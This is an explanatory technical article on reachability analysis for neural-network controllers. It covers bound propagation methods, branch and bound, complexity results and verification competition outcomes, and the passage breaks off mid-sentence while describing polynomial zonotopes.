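# Reachability analysis for learned controllers: bounding the states a neural-network control loop can reach

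## What does it mean to bound where a controlled system can go?

Reachability analysis is a branch of control theory and formal verification that computes the set of all states a dynamical system can enter. Althoff, Frehse and Girard, in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, describe this as the set reachable "from all initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters". Engineers use such sets to prove safety: if the set contains no crash, then no run of the modelled system crashes. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the controllers as formulas. Increasingly, the controller is a neural network trained to imitate an existing controller or to collect reward by trial and error, and nobody can tell how it will behave by inspecting its weights.

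### The closed loop

The system under control is the *plant*: a car, a pendulum, a spacecraft. Its state $x$ is a list of numbers, typically positions and speeds, and it changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, u, d),$$

where $u$ is the action that the controller chooses and $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind, that it does not choose. The analyst assigns no probabilities to $d$ and assumes only that it stays within a known set $D$. The network $N$ sets $u$ from $x$, the plant moves, the network reads the new state, and so on. Plant and controller acting on each other in this way form the *closed loop*.

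*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual model of a digital controller. At times $0, \delta, 2\delta, \dots$, the network reads the state and computes an action, and the plant runs under that fixed action until the next reading. This is called *sample-and-hold*, or "zero-order hold" in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026).

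Modelling a network as updating at intervals or as acting continuously produces two different closed loops, and the choice can decide the verdict. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. In one benchmark, a network that updates every 0.05 seconds controls an inverted pendulum, whose angle must stay between 0 and 1 from half a second to one second after the start. Three tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) proved that it does. A fourth, immrax, supports only networks that act continuously. With continuous control, a run from the upper corner of the permitted starting states is outside the safe range at half a second, so immrax returned the opposite verdict for the same network and pendulum.

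The permitted starting states form the *initial set* $X_0$. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, for example, the car in front starts somewhere between positions 90 and 110 and the following car between 10 and 11, each with a small range of speeds, and the front car then brakes. The *reachable set* at time $t$ contains every state the closed loop can be in at that moment:

$$R(t) = \{\, x(t) : x(0) \in X_0,\ d(s) \in D \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\}.$$

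The *reachable tube* up to time $t$ is the union of $R(s)$ over all $s$ from 0 to $t$. Safety questions are nearly always about the tube, since a car that is clear of an obstacle at five seconds may have hit it at three. For a sample-and-hold controller, the tube must also cover the motion between readings.

### An example small enough to solve exactly

Take a system with one state variable that moves in discrete steps, so that $x'$ means the next state (and not a derivative). The controller is a network with two neurons,

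$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0),$$

the plant is $x' = x - N(x)/2$, there is no disturbance, and the initial set is $[-1, 1]$.

Between $-1$ and $0$ only the first neuron is active, so $N(x) = x + 1$. Between $0$ and $1$ both are active, and $N(x) = (x+1) - x = 1$. Substituting into the plant gives

$$x' = \begin{cases} (x-1)/2 & \text{if } -1 \le x \le 0,\\ x - 1/2 & \text{if } 0 \le x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

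Both pieces increase with $x$ and they meet at $x = 0$, where each gives $-1/2$. The map is therefore continuous and increasing, and it carries an interval to the interval between the images of its endpoints. The left end never moves, because $-1$ maps to $-1$. The right end goes from $1$ to $0.5$, from $0.5$ to $0$, and from $0$ to $-0.5$. The exact reachable sets are

$$[-1,\,1] \;\to\; [-1,\,0.5] \;\to\; [-1,\,0] \;\to\; [-1,\,-0.5].$$

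The sets shrink towards the point $-1$, but the tube over these three steps is still all of $[-1, 1]$ because it includes the starting set.

### Over-approximation and the three verdicts

Exact answers are rare, and this one was possible because the example has one dimension and an increasing map. Huang and colleagues note that, for neural-network control systems in general, whether a given state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. So the tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. A method is *sound* if its computed set always contains the true one, given the stated model, and its *conservatism* is how much larger the computed set is.

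A crude analysis of the first step of the example notes that the state $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and the action $N(x)$ lies in $[0, 1]$, so $x - N(x)/2$ lies in $[-1.5, 1]$. This interval is sound, but it has length 2.5 and the true set has length 1.5. The excess arises because the calculation allows combinations that never occur, such as the state $-1$ with the action $1$.

The property "after one step the state is at most 1" is *verified*, because it follows even from the crude interval. "After one step the state is at most 0.4" is *falsified*, because the start $x = 1$ leads to $0.5$. "After one step the state is at most 0.75" is true, as the exact set shows, but the verdict is *unknown*, because the crude interval extends past 0.75 and no run breaks the property. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents to control engineers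 a verifier that uses these three words as its status codes.

An "unknown" result means that a tool could neither prove the property nor find a violation, so it is not evidence that the system is unsafe. In the 2026 competition, CORA returned unknown on a double pendulum with what the organisers call the less robust controller. CROWN-Reach verified the same property in 67 seconds by cutting the initial set into 225 pieces and bounding each separately. JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took about 14 minutes. The pendulum was therefore safe in the model, but CORA's computed set was too large to show it. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, the CORA team report that simulated runs look stable while the reachable set "explodes over time", and JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of starting velocities. The full benchmark may also be safe, but nobody in that competition proved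 it or found a violation.

An *under-approximation* contains only reachable states but may miss some. If it touches the failure states, then the property is false, as *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) points out. When neither approximation settles the question, the under-approximation still indicates how good the over-approximation is. In the example, the state $0.5$ is reachable after one step, so a computed upper end of $1$ can be too high by at most $0.5$. For systems with disturbances, *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018) requires that, for every allowed disturbance, some initial state leads to each state in the under-approximation, which is stricter than reachability under some disturbance. If such a set contains a failure state, the system can therefore fail whichever allowed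 disturbance occurs.

### Why simulation is not enough

A simulation follows one starting state under one disturbance. If that run enters the failure set, the property is false and the matter is settled. CROWN-Reach falsified the other double-pendulum instance with a single run from the corner where all four state variables equal 1.3. (That controller goes by the name "more robust", but it faced a tighter safety limit. A verdict belongs to a controller, an initial set and a property taken together.)

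A thousand runs without a failure prove nothing about starting states that weren't tested. The competition's airplane benchmark has six uncertain starting values, so testing every combination of ten samples of each takes a million runs and still leaves gaps between the samples. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, observe that industry relies on sampling because it scales, but that sampling cannot give formal guarantees. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, likewise describe falsification as good at finding bugs but weaker than verification in the guarantees it provides.

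Even a violation found in simulation is not conclusive, because a computer only approximates the solution to a differential equation and it could be numerical error. CORA's developers therefore use reachability analysis to enclose any violating run their simulator finds, "as simulations are not sound".

### A bound is not a forecast

A forecast names a likely path, whereas a bound excludes states. If the example usually starts near $0$, we could forecast a state near $-0.5$ after one step, but we would be wrong whenever it started at $1$. The bound $[-1.5, 1]$ does not indicate where in the interval the system will be, because it treats a state reached from one rare corner of the initial set the same as a state reached from nearly everywhere in the set.

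Unlike a forecast, which can be informative but false, a sound bound is always true of its model, though it may be too loose to be useful. For example, the interval $[-1000, 1000]$ is a sound bound for every step of the example system. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) defines the computed set as one that contains every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, and most of the technical work goes into keeping the sets small enough to be useful.

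### Forward, backward, and whose controller

*Forward* analysis starts from the initial set and computes where the system can go. *Backward* analysis starts from a target, often the failure set, and computes which states lead there. A disturbance can determine whether a state reaches the target, so Akinwande and colleagues separate the states that *must* reach it from those that *may*. In the example, if each step also adds a disturbance of at most $0.1$ in either direction and the failure set is everything from $0.25$ up, then among starts in $[-1, 1]$, those from $0.65$ up may fail after one step, since $0.65 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.25$. Only those from $0.85$ up must fail. Proving that the system avoids failure requires the "may" set, and the proof remains sound if the computed set is too large. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires the "must" set, and for that proof to be sound, the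 computed set cannot include states outside the true one.

The discussion so far concerned one fixed controller, but much of the research on backward reachability is about whether *any* controller could keep the system safe. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* with two aircraft, where the backward reachable set contains the configurations that could lead to a collision "despite the best possible control actions". The *backward reachable tube* extends this from failure at the end of a period to failure at any time within it. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), the tube contains the states from which the worst-case disturbance forces the system into the failure set whatever the controller does. Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute the tube by solving for a function of the state whose sign shows whether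 that state is inside it.

The example shows how the two questions differ if we again drop the disturbance, let the controller choose any action from $0$ to $1$, and now make the failure set everything at or below $-0.9$. From $x = -0.5$, the network $N$ takes the state to $-0.75$, then $-0.875$, then $-0.9375$, which is a failure. But a controller that always chose $0$ would leave the state at $-0.5$ forever. So $-0.5$ is outside the tube in the "whatever the controller does" sense, even though the network fails from there. Proof that a safe controller exists is therefore not evidence that the trained network is safe. However, if every controller can be forced to fail from a given state, so can the network.

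### Where the methods came from

Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes (1971) treated disturbances as unknown but bounded, without assigning them probabilities, and asked when a controller can keep the state inside a prescribed tube whatever the disturbance does. Patrick and Radhia Cousot (1977) developed abstract interpretation for computer programs. The analyst runs the program on a description of many values at once, such as an interval, under rules which ensure that the result covers every real execution. In the 1990s researchers built tools to compute reachable sets for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, as a thermostat and its heater do. They also proved that even simple reachability questions are undecidable for hybrid systems in general.

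Tools for neural-network controllers date from about 2018. Zhang and colleagues list Verisig, Sherlock and ReachNN among those of 2019. The competition behind the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* first included such controllers that year, and the 2026 round was the eighth to do so. Huang and colleagues saw the network as the obstacle at the time. Existing software such as Flow* and CORA could already enclose the motion of a nonlinear plant, but it lacked an accurate enclosure of the network's outputs, as a function of its inputs, at every control step.

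## How are a neural network's outputs bounded for a whole set of inputs?

A trained network is a fixed sequence of simple operations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an *activation function* such as ReLU. To bound the outputs for a whole set of inputs, verification tools track a set that contains every value the network can produce at each step. They use a simpler set than the exact one, which soon has too many corners to store. This method is an application of abstract interpretation, which the Cousots developed for analyzing computer programs.

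### Soundness survives composition, precision does not

The analyst first picks a family of shapes, for instance boxes, in which each number varies within its own interval. Every operation $g$ in the network then needs a counterpart $g^\#$ that works on shapes and satisfies $g(S) \subseteq g^\#(S)$ for every shape $S$. If an operation $h$ follows $g$ and both have sound counterparts, then

$$h(g(S)) \;\subseteq\; h(g^\#(S)) \;\subseteq\; h^\#(g^\#(S)).$$

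The first inclusion holds because enlarging a set can only enlarge its image. The second holds because $h^\#$ is sound for every shape, including $g^\#(S)$. Repeating the argument layer by layer covers a network of any depth, so a proof of soundness only has to check a few kinds of operation. (Programs with loops also need a device called widening, to cover any number of repetitions. A network that runs each layer once does not.)

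*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) lists the operations in a ReLU network and the interval version of each. ReLU takes $[l, u]$ to $[\mathrm{ReLU}(l), \mathrm{ReLU}(u)]$, and the sum of $[a, b]$ and $[c, d]$ is $[a+c, b+d]$. Both rules are exact for boxes. The loss of precision comes from copying one number to two neurons. The pairs $(x, x)$ form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around it is a square, most of whose points are pairs of different numbers.

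The example network $N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ makes this kind of copy. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, the first neuron's output lies in $[0, 2]$ and the second's in $[0, 1]$, so interval arithmetic puts the difference in $[-1, 2]$, while the true range is $[0, 1]$. For the difference to reach 2, $x$ would have to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0 in the second.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of such dependence by writing every quantity in terms of shared coefficients:

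$$x = c + e_1 g_1 + \dots + e_k g_k, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1.$$

Weights and additions are exact on zonotopes, because they only transform the centre $c$ and the generators $g_i$. The error comes from the activation functions. If a neuron's input lies in $[l, u]$ with $l \ge 0$, ReLU changes nothing, and if $u \le 0$ its output is zero, so neither case causes any error. A neuron with $l < 0 < u$ is *undecided* (the literature often says "unstable"), and its bent graph needs an enclosure between two straight lines:

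$$a x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the graph never rises above this line because it bends upward. The lower line is valid for every $a$ from 0 to 1, since $ax \le x$ for positive $x$ and $ax \le 0$ for negative $x$.

A standard zonotope needs the two lines to be parallel, so $a$ must equal $u/(u-l)$. A new coefficient then records the position between them. In the example, write $x = e_1$. The first neuron's input lies in $[0, 2]$, so its output is exactly $1 + e_1$. The second neuron is undecided on $[-1, 1]$, both lines have slope $1/2$, and its output becomes $e_1/2 + 1/4 + e_2/4$. Subtracting gives

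$$N = \tfrac34 + \tfrac12 e_1 - \tfrac14 e_2,$$

which ranges over $[0, 1.5]$. The lower end is now exact, because $e_1$ appears in both neurons and partly cancels.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. In the example $N(x) = x + 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and because ReLU enters with a minus sign, its upper line gives the lower bound on $N$ and its lower line gives the upper bound:

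$$\frac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; N(x) \;\le\; 1 + (1-a)x.$$

Over $[-1, 1]$ the right-hand side is at most $2 - a$. With $a = 1$ the result is $[0, 1]$, which is exact. With $a = 1/2$ it is $[0, 1.5]$, the same as the zonotope's, and with $a = 0$ it is $[0, 2]$, which is wider than the zonotope's. So linear bounds are more precise than zonotopes only if the slopes are well chosen.

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two early versions of the method, set each slope by a rule of thumb, with $a = 1$ if the interval reaches further above zero than below it and $a = 0$ if it reaches further below. In the example, the interval reaches equally far in both directions. A later version, alpha-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of all undecided neurons by gradient steps that tighten the final bound. Every value from 0 to 1 is sound, so the optimiser can stop at any time and the proof still holds. In the example, the upper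 bound $2 - a$ falls as $a$ grows, so the steps lead to $a = 1$.

Li and colleagues describe how to bound a deep network's output by working backward. For a lower bound, the calculation starts with the output written as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line. Substituting the layer's weights then expresses the bound in terms of the previous layer, and these steps repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, which reaches its minimum over a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient is at its highest.

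The lines depend on $l$ and $u$ for each neuron, so the tool has to compute those first. Of the options Li and colleagues mention, running the same backward procedure on every neuron as though it were the output gives the tightest bounds. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and graphics processors can run many passes at once. The bounds are also still functions of the state $x$, which helps in control when the network's action has to be combined with the plant's equations.

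Straight lines can also bound the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid. Li and colleagues give the method for sine, which has the same pattern of curvature between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, bending upward to the left of zero and downward to the right. Where the curve bends downward, the chord between the interval's ends lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where it bends upward, the chord lies above and any tangent lies below. On an interval that straddles zero, both bounds are tangents. On $[0, 1]$, for example, tanh lies between $0.761x$ and $0.787x + 0.069$, with the numbers rounded outward to keep the bounds sound. Unlike ReLU, tanh is not exactly straight on any interval, so some gap between the bounds always remains, but halving a short interval cuts the gap to roughly a quarter.

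### Star sets, exact sets and curved sets

A *star set* has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but its coefficients can satisfy any list of linear inequalities rather than only lying between $-1$ and $1$. At an undecided ReLU with output $y$, the tool can therefore impose $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$ and the upper line together. These three inequalities form a triangle, and the tool does not have to choose a slope. In the example they give $[0, 1]$ immediately. However, finding the largest or smallest value of any quantity requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum.

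Star sets can also be exact. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, note that a ReLU network turns a set with flat sides into a finite union of such sets. A tool can compute that union by splitting the set at each undecided neuron into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the tool NNV first searches for a violation by simulation, then tries loose star sets, then tighter ones, and uses the exact method only if those fail. The exact method can also produce the complete set of inputs that violate a property. But $k$ undecided neurons allow up to $2^k$ pieces. For a network of 300 neurons, the limit is about $10^{90}$, though most of the combinations cannot occur.

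*Polynomial zonotopes*, which CORA uses, let the coefficients multiply one another, so the set can have curved sides and need not be convex (a convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). Activation functions can then be enclosed between curves. On $[-1, 1]$, ReLU lies between $(x+1)^2/4 - 1/4$ and $(x+1)^2/4$, a band half as wide as the ordinary zonotope's. This band gives the example a range of $[0, 1.25]$, which is tighter than the ordinary zonotope's range but looser than the range from linear bounds with the right slope. Curved sets are more useful when the plant's equations are also nonlinear.

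### What these shapes cannot prove

More careful arithmetic does not remove all of the error. Mirman and colleagues proved two limits on interval analysis for networks that sort points on a line into two classes and must classify a neighbourhood of each point correctly. For a data set of just three points, no ReLU network of any architecture allows interval analysis to prove every such requirement that ought to hold. The second limit applies to networks with one hidden layer, when the points are 2 apart with alternating classes and the network must be right within distance $\alpha$ of each, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. Interval analysis then fails for every such network once there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, which is nine points when $\alpha$ is one half. The failure is due to interval analysis, because one-hidden-layer networks that classify all these neighbourhoods correctly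 do exist.

The triangle, the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, also has limits. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) puts the linear-programming verifiers of the time into one framework and computes the best bound that any method in it could achieve. That bound was not tight in any of the cases tested. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a later proof that the triangle cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

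Mao and colleagues show that enclosing several neurons jointly is not enough either. In their example, the first layer of a network maps a square of inputs to a two-armed set in the plane, with one arm ending at $(2, 0)$ and the other at $(0, 2)$. The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 everywhere on that set. But a convex set that contains the ends of both arms must also contain their midpoint $(1, 1)$, where the expression is 0. So a method that passes one convex set from layer to layer cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it treats together.

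Mao and colleagues also prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that the problem persists for sigmoid and tanh networks and for methods that treat any fixed number of layers jointly. They give two remedies. One is to rewrite the network with extra neurons so that it computes the same function but is easier to bound. The other, which most leading tools use, is to divide the set of inputs into smaller sets.

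### Branch and bound

If $[-1, 1]$ is split at zero, both neurons of the example are decided on each half, so zonotopes and linear bounds give the exact range $[0, 1]$. Interval arithmetic still gives $[0, 2]$ on the half $[0, 1]$, because it subtracts $[0, 1]$ from $[1, 2]$. Cutting that half into $n$ equal pieces lowers the upper bound to $1 + 1/n$, so 100 pieces are enough to prove that $N(x) \le 1.01$, but no number of equal pieces is enough to prove that $N(x) \le 1$.

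*Branch and bound* automates the splitting. The tool bounds the network's outputs over the whole input set. If the bound proves the property, the tool discards the set; otherwise, it splits the set and repeats the process on each piece. The property is verified when no pieces remain and falsified if the tool finds an input that violates it. If time runs out first, the result is unknown. The choice of input to split matters a great deal. A simple rule is to halve the widest input range. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply the width of each range by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then halve the range with the largest product, though they note that this doesn't always help. Their verifier can process tens of thousands of pieces at a time.

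Splitting the input set works well for controllers with only a few inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 4 pieces for two inputs and 64 for six, but more than $10^{900}$ for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values. For networks with many inputs, tools usually split undecided neurons instead, considering the on and off cases separately.

Neuron splitting has a complication, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, point out: plain linear bound propagation treats each neuron independently, so it has no way to use the condition that defines the case. Suppose the example's second neuron is off. Its output is then 0 and the network is $x + 1$. But propagation still takes the maximum over the original interval $[-1, 1]$ and returns 2, although the neuron is off only when $x \le 0$. Beta-CROWN brings the condition back with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a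 number $\beta \ge 0$ that puts a price on breaking it. Whenever $x \le 0$, the term $-\beta x$ is zero or positive, so

$$x + 1 \;\le\; x + 1 - \beta x.$$

The right-hand side is therefore a sound upper bound for this case, and the tool can maximise it over all of $[-1, 1]$ without enforcing the condition. The maximum is $1 + |1 - \beta|$, which equals the exact value 1 when $\beta = 1$. In a large network, each split neuron has its own multiplier, and the tool optimises the multipliers together with the slopes $a$. A poor choice of $\beta$, like a poor choice of slopes, loosens the bound but never makes it unsound.

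### Why exact answers can be expensive

Branch and bound on a ReLU network always finishes if it splits neurons, because there are finitely many on-off combinations, but it may take too long to be practical. In 2017 Katz and colleagues showed that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether some input that meets given linear constraints produces an output that meets its own linear constraints. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No known algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

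The original proof had a gap. The obvious certificate is the input itself, but inputs are real numbers, and the proof didn't limit how many digits they might need. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and proved that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the missing size limit directly and shows that the problem is in NP for every piecewise-linear activation function. One can see this by using a different certificate, a list of which linear piece each neuron is on. Fixing that list makes the network linear, so a linear program can check in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists.

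The result means that, unless every NP problem is easy to solve, a method that is always correct and never returns "unknown" must take impractically long on some networks, though not necessarily on all of them. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses the same kind of construction as the hardness proof to encode random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables as small ReLU networks, and four tools solved all 100 puzzles. Reachability for the closed loop is harder in principle because it is undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that, with no limit on the number of steps, it stays undecidable even if the plant only copies the network's output into the next state.

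### How far the tools get on networks alone

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verifiers on networks without a separate plant since 2020. In 2026, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 problems in the main track, on hardware of equal cost. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with linear bounds whose slopes it optimises, came first by solving 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108.

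The competition's oldest benchmark shows how much of this is due to splitting. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified them, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and alpha-CROWN without any splitting, proved 54 of the 139. Agate, an unfinished tool that uses plain intervals but splits the inputs, proved 85. The two ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough, but on these networks, which have only five inputs, crude bounds with splitting did better than tighter bounds without it.

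Results were weaker on a set of 60 problems that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, chose to be difficult. These concern image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, and alpha-beta-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of them in runs of 1,000 seconds. The best tool solved 38, and SuperSimple proved none. The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters. On a benchmark about the stability of learned controllers, whose network has 275 parameters, it and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties, and no other tool proved any. This is probably because the controller's input set is a large region of states, which leaves many neurons that could be either active or inactive, whereas a small change to one image leaves most neurons fixed in one state.

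These scores are imperfect evidence of soundness. When tools disagree, the organisers accept "violated" only with an input that demonstrates it. They have no comparable check for "verified", which stands unless another tool finds a violation or the answer is known in advance. SobolBox, which estimates a network's range by sampling, received no penalty for 115 claimed proofs on ACAS Xu, although its developer calls such results unsound. On a benchmark of image generators, two of its answers were wrong. Ladner and colleagues also count 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one each from CORA and alpha-beta-CROWN, in a tally that includes missing counterexamples. Even a mathematically sound method can be implemented with errors, and the organisers eventually want to require every "verified" verdict to come with a proof that others can check.

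## How are those bounds carried through the plant, step after step?

Bounds on a network cover its response to one reading of the state. To bound the closed loop, a tool also has to work out where the resulting actions can take the plant, bound the network again over the states it finds there, and so on. Huang and colleagues give the basic algorithm. It starts from the initial set $X_0$ and repeats three steps for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ up to a time limit:

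1. Compute a set $U_i$ that contains the network's action for every state in $X_i$.
2. Enclose all motion of the plant over one control period, from any start in $X_i$, with any action in $U_i$ held constant and under any allowed disturbance.
3. Evaluate this enclosure at the end of the period. The result is $X_{i+1}$.

If $X_i$ contains every state the closed loop can be in at reading $i$, then $U_i$ contains every action the network can output there, and $X_{i+1}$ contains every state the loop can be in at the next reading. By induction, the sets are sound for all periods, and the enclosures from step 2 together contain the reachable tube.

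The tool then compares the sets with the specification. To prove that the system avoids a failure set, it checks that no enclosure from step 2 touches that set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it looks for an end set that lies entirely inside the goal. In *Closing the Loop*, which presents the tool CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues define success separately for each run, so runs may reach the goal at different times. The goal check requires the whole set to be inside the goal at one moment, so it fails if the fastest runs leave before the slowest arrive, even though every run succeeds.

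### Enclosing the plant's motion

Step 2 requires a set that contains the solutions of a differential equation, and few such equations have solutions that can be written as a formula. Many tools use a *Taylor model*, which Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino introduced. It consists of a polynomial $p$ and an interval $I$ that contains the remaining error. Here the polynomial's variables are the starting state and the time $t$ since the start. The held action can be an extra state variable with zero rate of change.

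To add two Taylor models, the tool adds their polynomials and adds their intervals. Multiplying them produces terms of higher degree, so the tool removes the terms above a chosen degree, bounds them, and adds that bound to the interval.

To find the polynomial, the tool rewrites the differential equation as an integral:

$$x(t) = x_0 + \int_0^t f(x(s), u)\, ds.$$

Inserting a rough polynomial for $x(s)$ on the right-hand side gives a better one, and repeating this a few times usually gives a good approximation $p$. The guarantee comes from a separate check on the remainder. The tool picks a candidate interval $I$, inserts $p + I$ on the right-hand side, and tests whether the result lies inside $p + I$. If it does, a fixed-point theorem implies that $p + I$ contains a solution. Huang and colleagues require $f$ to satisfy a smoothness condition, which ensures that the plant's equations have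 only one solution from each starting state, so $p + I$ contains the true trajectory.

Take $dx/dt = -x$ with $x_0$ in $[-1, 1]$, a step of length $0.1$, and $p = x_0(1 - t + t^2/2)$. If the guessed interval is $[-r, r]$, the right-hand side becomes

$$x_0\left(1 - t + \tfrac{t^2}{2} - \tfrac{t^3}{6}\right) + \text{an error of at most } 0.1\,r.$$

The new cubic term is at most $0.1^3/6$, or about $0.000167$, so the guess passes if $0.000167 + 0.1r \le r$. With $r = 0.0002$, the left side is $0.000187$ and the guess passes. With $r = 0.0001$, it is $0.000177$ and the guess fails, so the tool must try a larger interval. If the step had length 2, the left side would be at least $2r$ and no guess could pass. Tools therefore often divide a control period into several short steps and start each one from the end of the last. Each Taylor model is valid for every $t$ in its step, so together the models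 cover the motion between readings.

The tool can also use zonotopes for this. If the plant's equations are linear, the set at the end of a step is a linear image of the set at the start, and zonotopes represent such images exactly. For the times in between, the tool encloses the start and end sets together and widens the result, because the runs follow curves. In the example above, a run departs from the straight line between its start and end by at most $0.1^2/8 = 0.00125$. For a nonlinear plant, the tool linearises $f$ around the centre of the set and treats the linearisation error as an extra disturbance. That error depends on how far the states travel, which the tool is still computing, so here too it guesses a bound and then checks it.

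### Where the network meets the plant

Zhang and colleagues note that feeding the network's output range into a tool that analyzes the plant gives loose reachable sets after a few control steps, even though the network and plant analyses are each tight on their own.

The running example shows why. Its plant, $x' = x - N(x)/2$, moves in discrete steps, so there is no differential equation to enclose and any looseness comes from the junction. A tool that computes the exact range of $N$, $[0, 1]$, but passes on nothing else about the network gets the crude interval $[-1.5, 1]$ found earlier for the first step. On that set the range of $N$ is still $[0, 1]$, because $N(x) = 0$ for every $x \le -1$. So the lower end falls by $1/2$ at every step and the upper end never moves. After ten steps the computed set is $[-6, 1]$, while the true set has shrunk to about $[-1, -0.996]$.

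The remedy is to pass on the action as a function of the state. Linear bound propagation gave

$$\frac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; N(x) \;\le\; 1 + (1-a)x, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

where $a$ is the slope of the line below the undecided ReLU. The action enters the plant with a minus sign, so the upper bound on $N$ gives the lower bound on $x'$ and vice versa:

$$x - \frac{1 + (1-a)x}{2} \;\le\; x' \;\le\; x - \frac{x+1}{4},$$

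which simplifies to

$$\frac{(1+a)x - 1}{2} \;\le\; x' \;\le\; \frac{3x - 1}{4}.$$

Both sides increase with $x$, so the right side is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals $0.5$, and the left side is smallest at $x = -1$, where it equals $-1 - a/2$. With $a = 0$ the result is the exact set, $[-1, 0.5]$. With $a = 1$ it is $[-1.5, 0.5]$.

Yet $a = 1$ was the best slope for the network alone, because it makes the upper bound on $N$ the constant 1, the true maximum. That constant also allows the action 1 at the state $-1$, where the network's real action is 0. With $a = 0$ the bound is $1 + x$. This is a poor bound on the network's range, since it reaches 2 at $x = 1$, but it is exact at $x = -1$, which determines the lower end of the next set. Choosing $a = 0$ again at the second step gives $[-1, 0]$. After that the second neuron is always off and the bounds are exact, so the tool still computes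 the true set after ten steps.

Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, preserve this dependence by describing every part of the loop with the same symbols. In the example, the state is $e_1$ and the zonotope for the action is $\tfrac34 + \tfrac12 e_1 - \tfrac14 e_2$. Subtracting half the action from the state gives

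$$x' = -\tfrac38 + \tfrac34 e_1 + \tfrac18 e_2,$$

which ranges over $[-1.25, 0.5]$. If the tool had given the action new coefficients of its own, the result would have been $[-1.75, 1]$.

### One representation for both halves

CORA carries a polynomial zonotope through both the network and the plant. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, explain the network half. For each neuron, the tool bounds the input by an interval $[l, u]$, chooses a quadratic close to the activation function on that interval, applies the quadratic to the set, and adds an interval that covers the largest gap between the two functions. Polynomial zonotopes represent the image under a quadratic exactly, so this gap is the only error the activation function introduces. For an undecided ReLU, one option is the parabola

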